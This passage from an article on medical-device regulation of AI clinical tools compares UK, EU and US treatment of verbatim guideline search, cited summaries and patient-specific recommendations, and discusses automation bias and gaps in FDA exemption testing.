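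The withdrawal applies to a tool that writes answers. A hospital in Paris or Leeds can still build a search tool for its own guidelines, and if the tool shows only generic guideline text, the hospital would have a good argument that device law does not cover it.

### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so OpenEvidence's reason is harder to apply there. Telecare Aware's explanation is that British regulatory guidance has been similar to the EU's.

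In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices, and it also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under its long-standing software guidance, a tool may fall outside device law if it only gives a professional reference information, because the professional relies on their own knowledge to decide. This changes if the software interprets data that the professional doesn't review. The MHRA's approach is closer to the American one than to the MDCG's, though it is guidance and not a statutory exemption.

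The two kinds of tool can be hard to tell apart. iatroX, a UK vendor with a commercial interest in the question, points out that a document search and a system giving patient-specific recommendations can both look like a conversation. The MHRA has faced a similar problem with ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts notes, and has published examples that do and do not count as medical devices. The rules may change further. Craven (2026), in the regulatory news briefing *Recon*, reported on 10 September that the UK had unveiled recommendations for regulating AI in medicine, though these do not change the law by themselves.

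### The rules applied to three designs

Three tools might respond differently to the question asked earlier about the ten-line guideline on acute kidney injury, "Which medicines should I stop or change?" The first prints guideline lines word for word. The second writes a summary with links to the guideline. The third reads a named patient's record and recommends stopping that patient's ramipril (an ACE inhibitor) and metformin.

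| Design | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim guideline lines | Probably not a device | Probably not a device if the tool ignores the patient's details |
| Cited summary | Probably not a device if the doctor can open the sources and the decision isn't time-critical | Arguable for general questions; a device if it uses a patient's details to guide care |
| Recommendation for a named patient | Not a device if it offers options and shows the basis; the FDA may tolerate a single option; a device if time-critical | A device, normally class IIa or higher, and so high-risk under the AI Act |

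In the United Kingdom, device law would probably cover the third tool but not the first, and the summary is again the hard case.

The tool that quotes sources verbatim faces the lightest regulation everywhere, yet it omitted the line about metformin in the earlier example. Neither the FDA nor a notified body would have tested it for such omissions. The legal treatment is still defensible, because the same doctor could have missed the line in the guideline itself, and regulating every searchable document would be unreasonable.

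Summaries are the hardest output to classify. In Medtech Insight's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*, Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation, says it could be argued either way whether clinical summarisation tools meet the EU definition of a medical device. A general summary of a guideline is similar to a textbook, but the model may overstate a recommendation. An American developer can satisfy the fourth criterion for exemption from device regulation by linking to the guideline, but the doctor has to open the link to discover the error.

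Of the three tools, the one that reads the patient's record is the most heavily regulated in Europe, and rightly, since a mistake about a named patient's treatment leads directly to action. But it is also the most likely to detect the metformin, because it is on the patient's chart. A hospital that chose the verbatim tool to avoid device law would lose that protection.

### Being able to check and actually checking

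American law gives most weight to whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. Evidence on automation bias suggests that this test is too lenient. The FDA treats lack of time as the main reason a professional cannot review the basis, but in the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled physicians who were not dealing with an emergency.

A product can also meet the legal test by supplying more references than any doctor has time to open, so the FDA's new advice to avoid information overload is sensible. But applying that advice to passages has a drawback, because a tool that shows only the lines most relevant to the decision will omit more of the source.

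The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion. Such a test could include planted faults, as in the experiment proposed earlier, but the agency does not require this or specify what share of clinicians must notice the faults. European device manufacturers must keep collecting safety and performance data after sale, and those data could include how often users open a source. Makers of tools outside device law have no such duty in the United States or Europe.

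The exemption removes much of the pressure to test its main assumption. The FDA can end the exemption for a particular kind of software if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but makers of exempt software do not have to send the agency the incident reports that would support such a finding.
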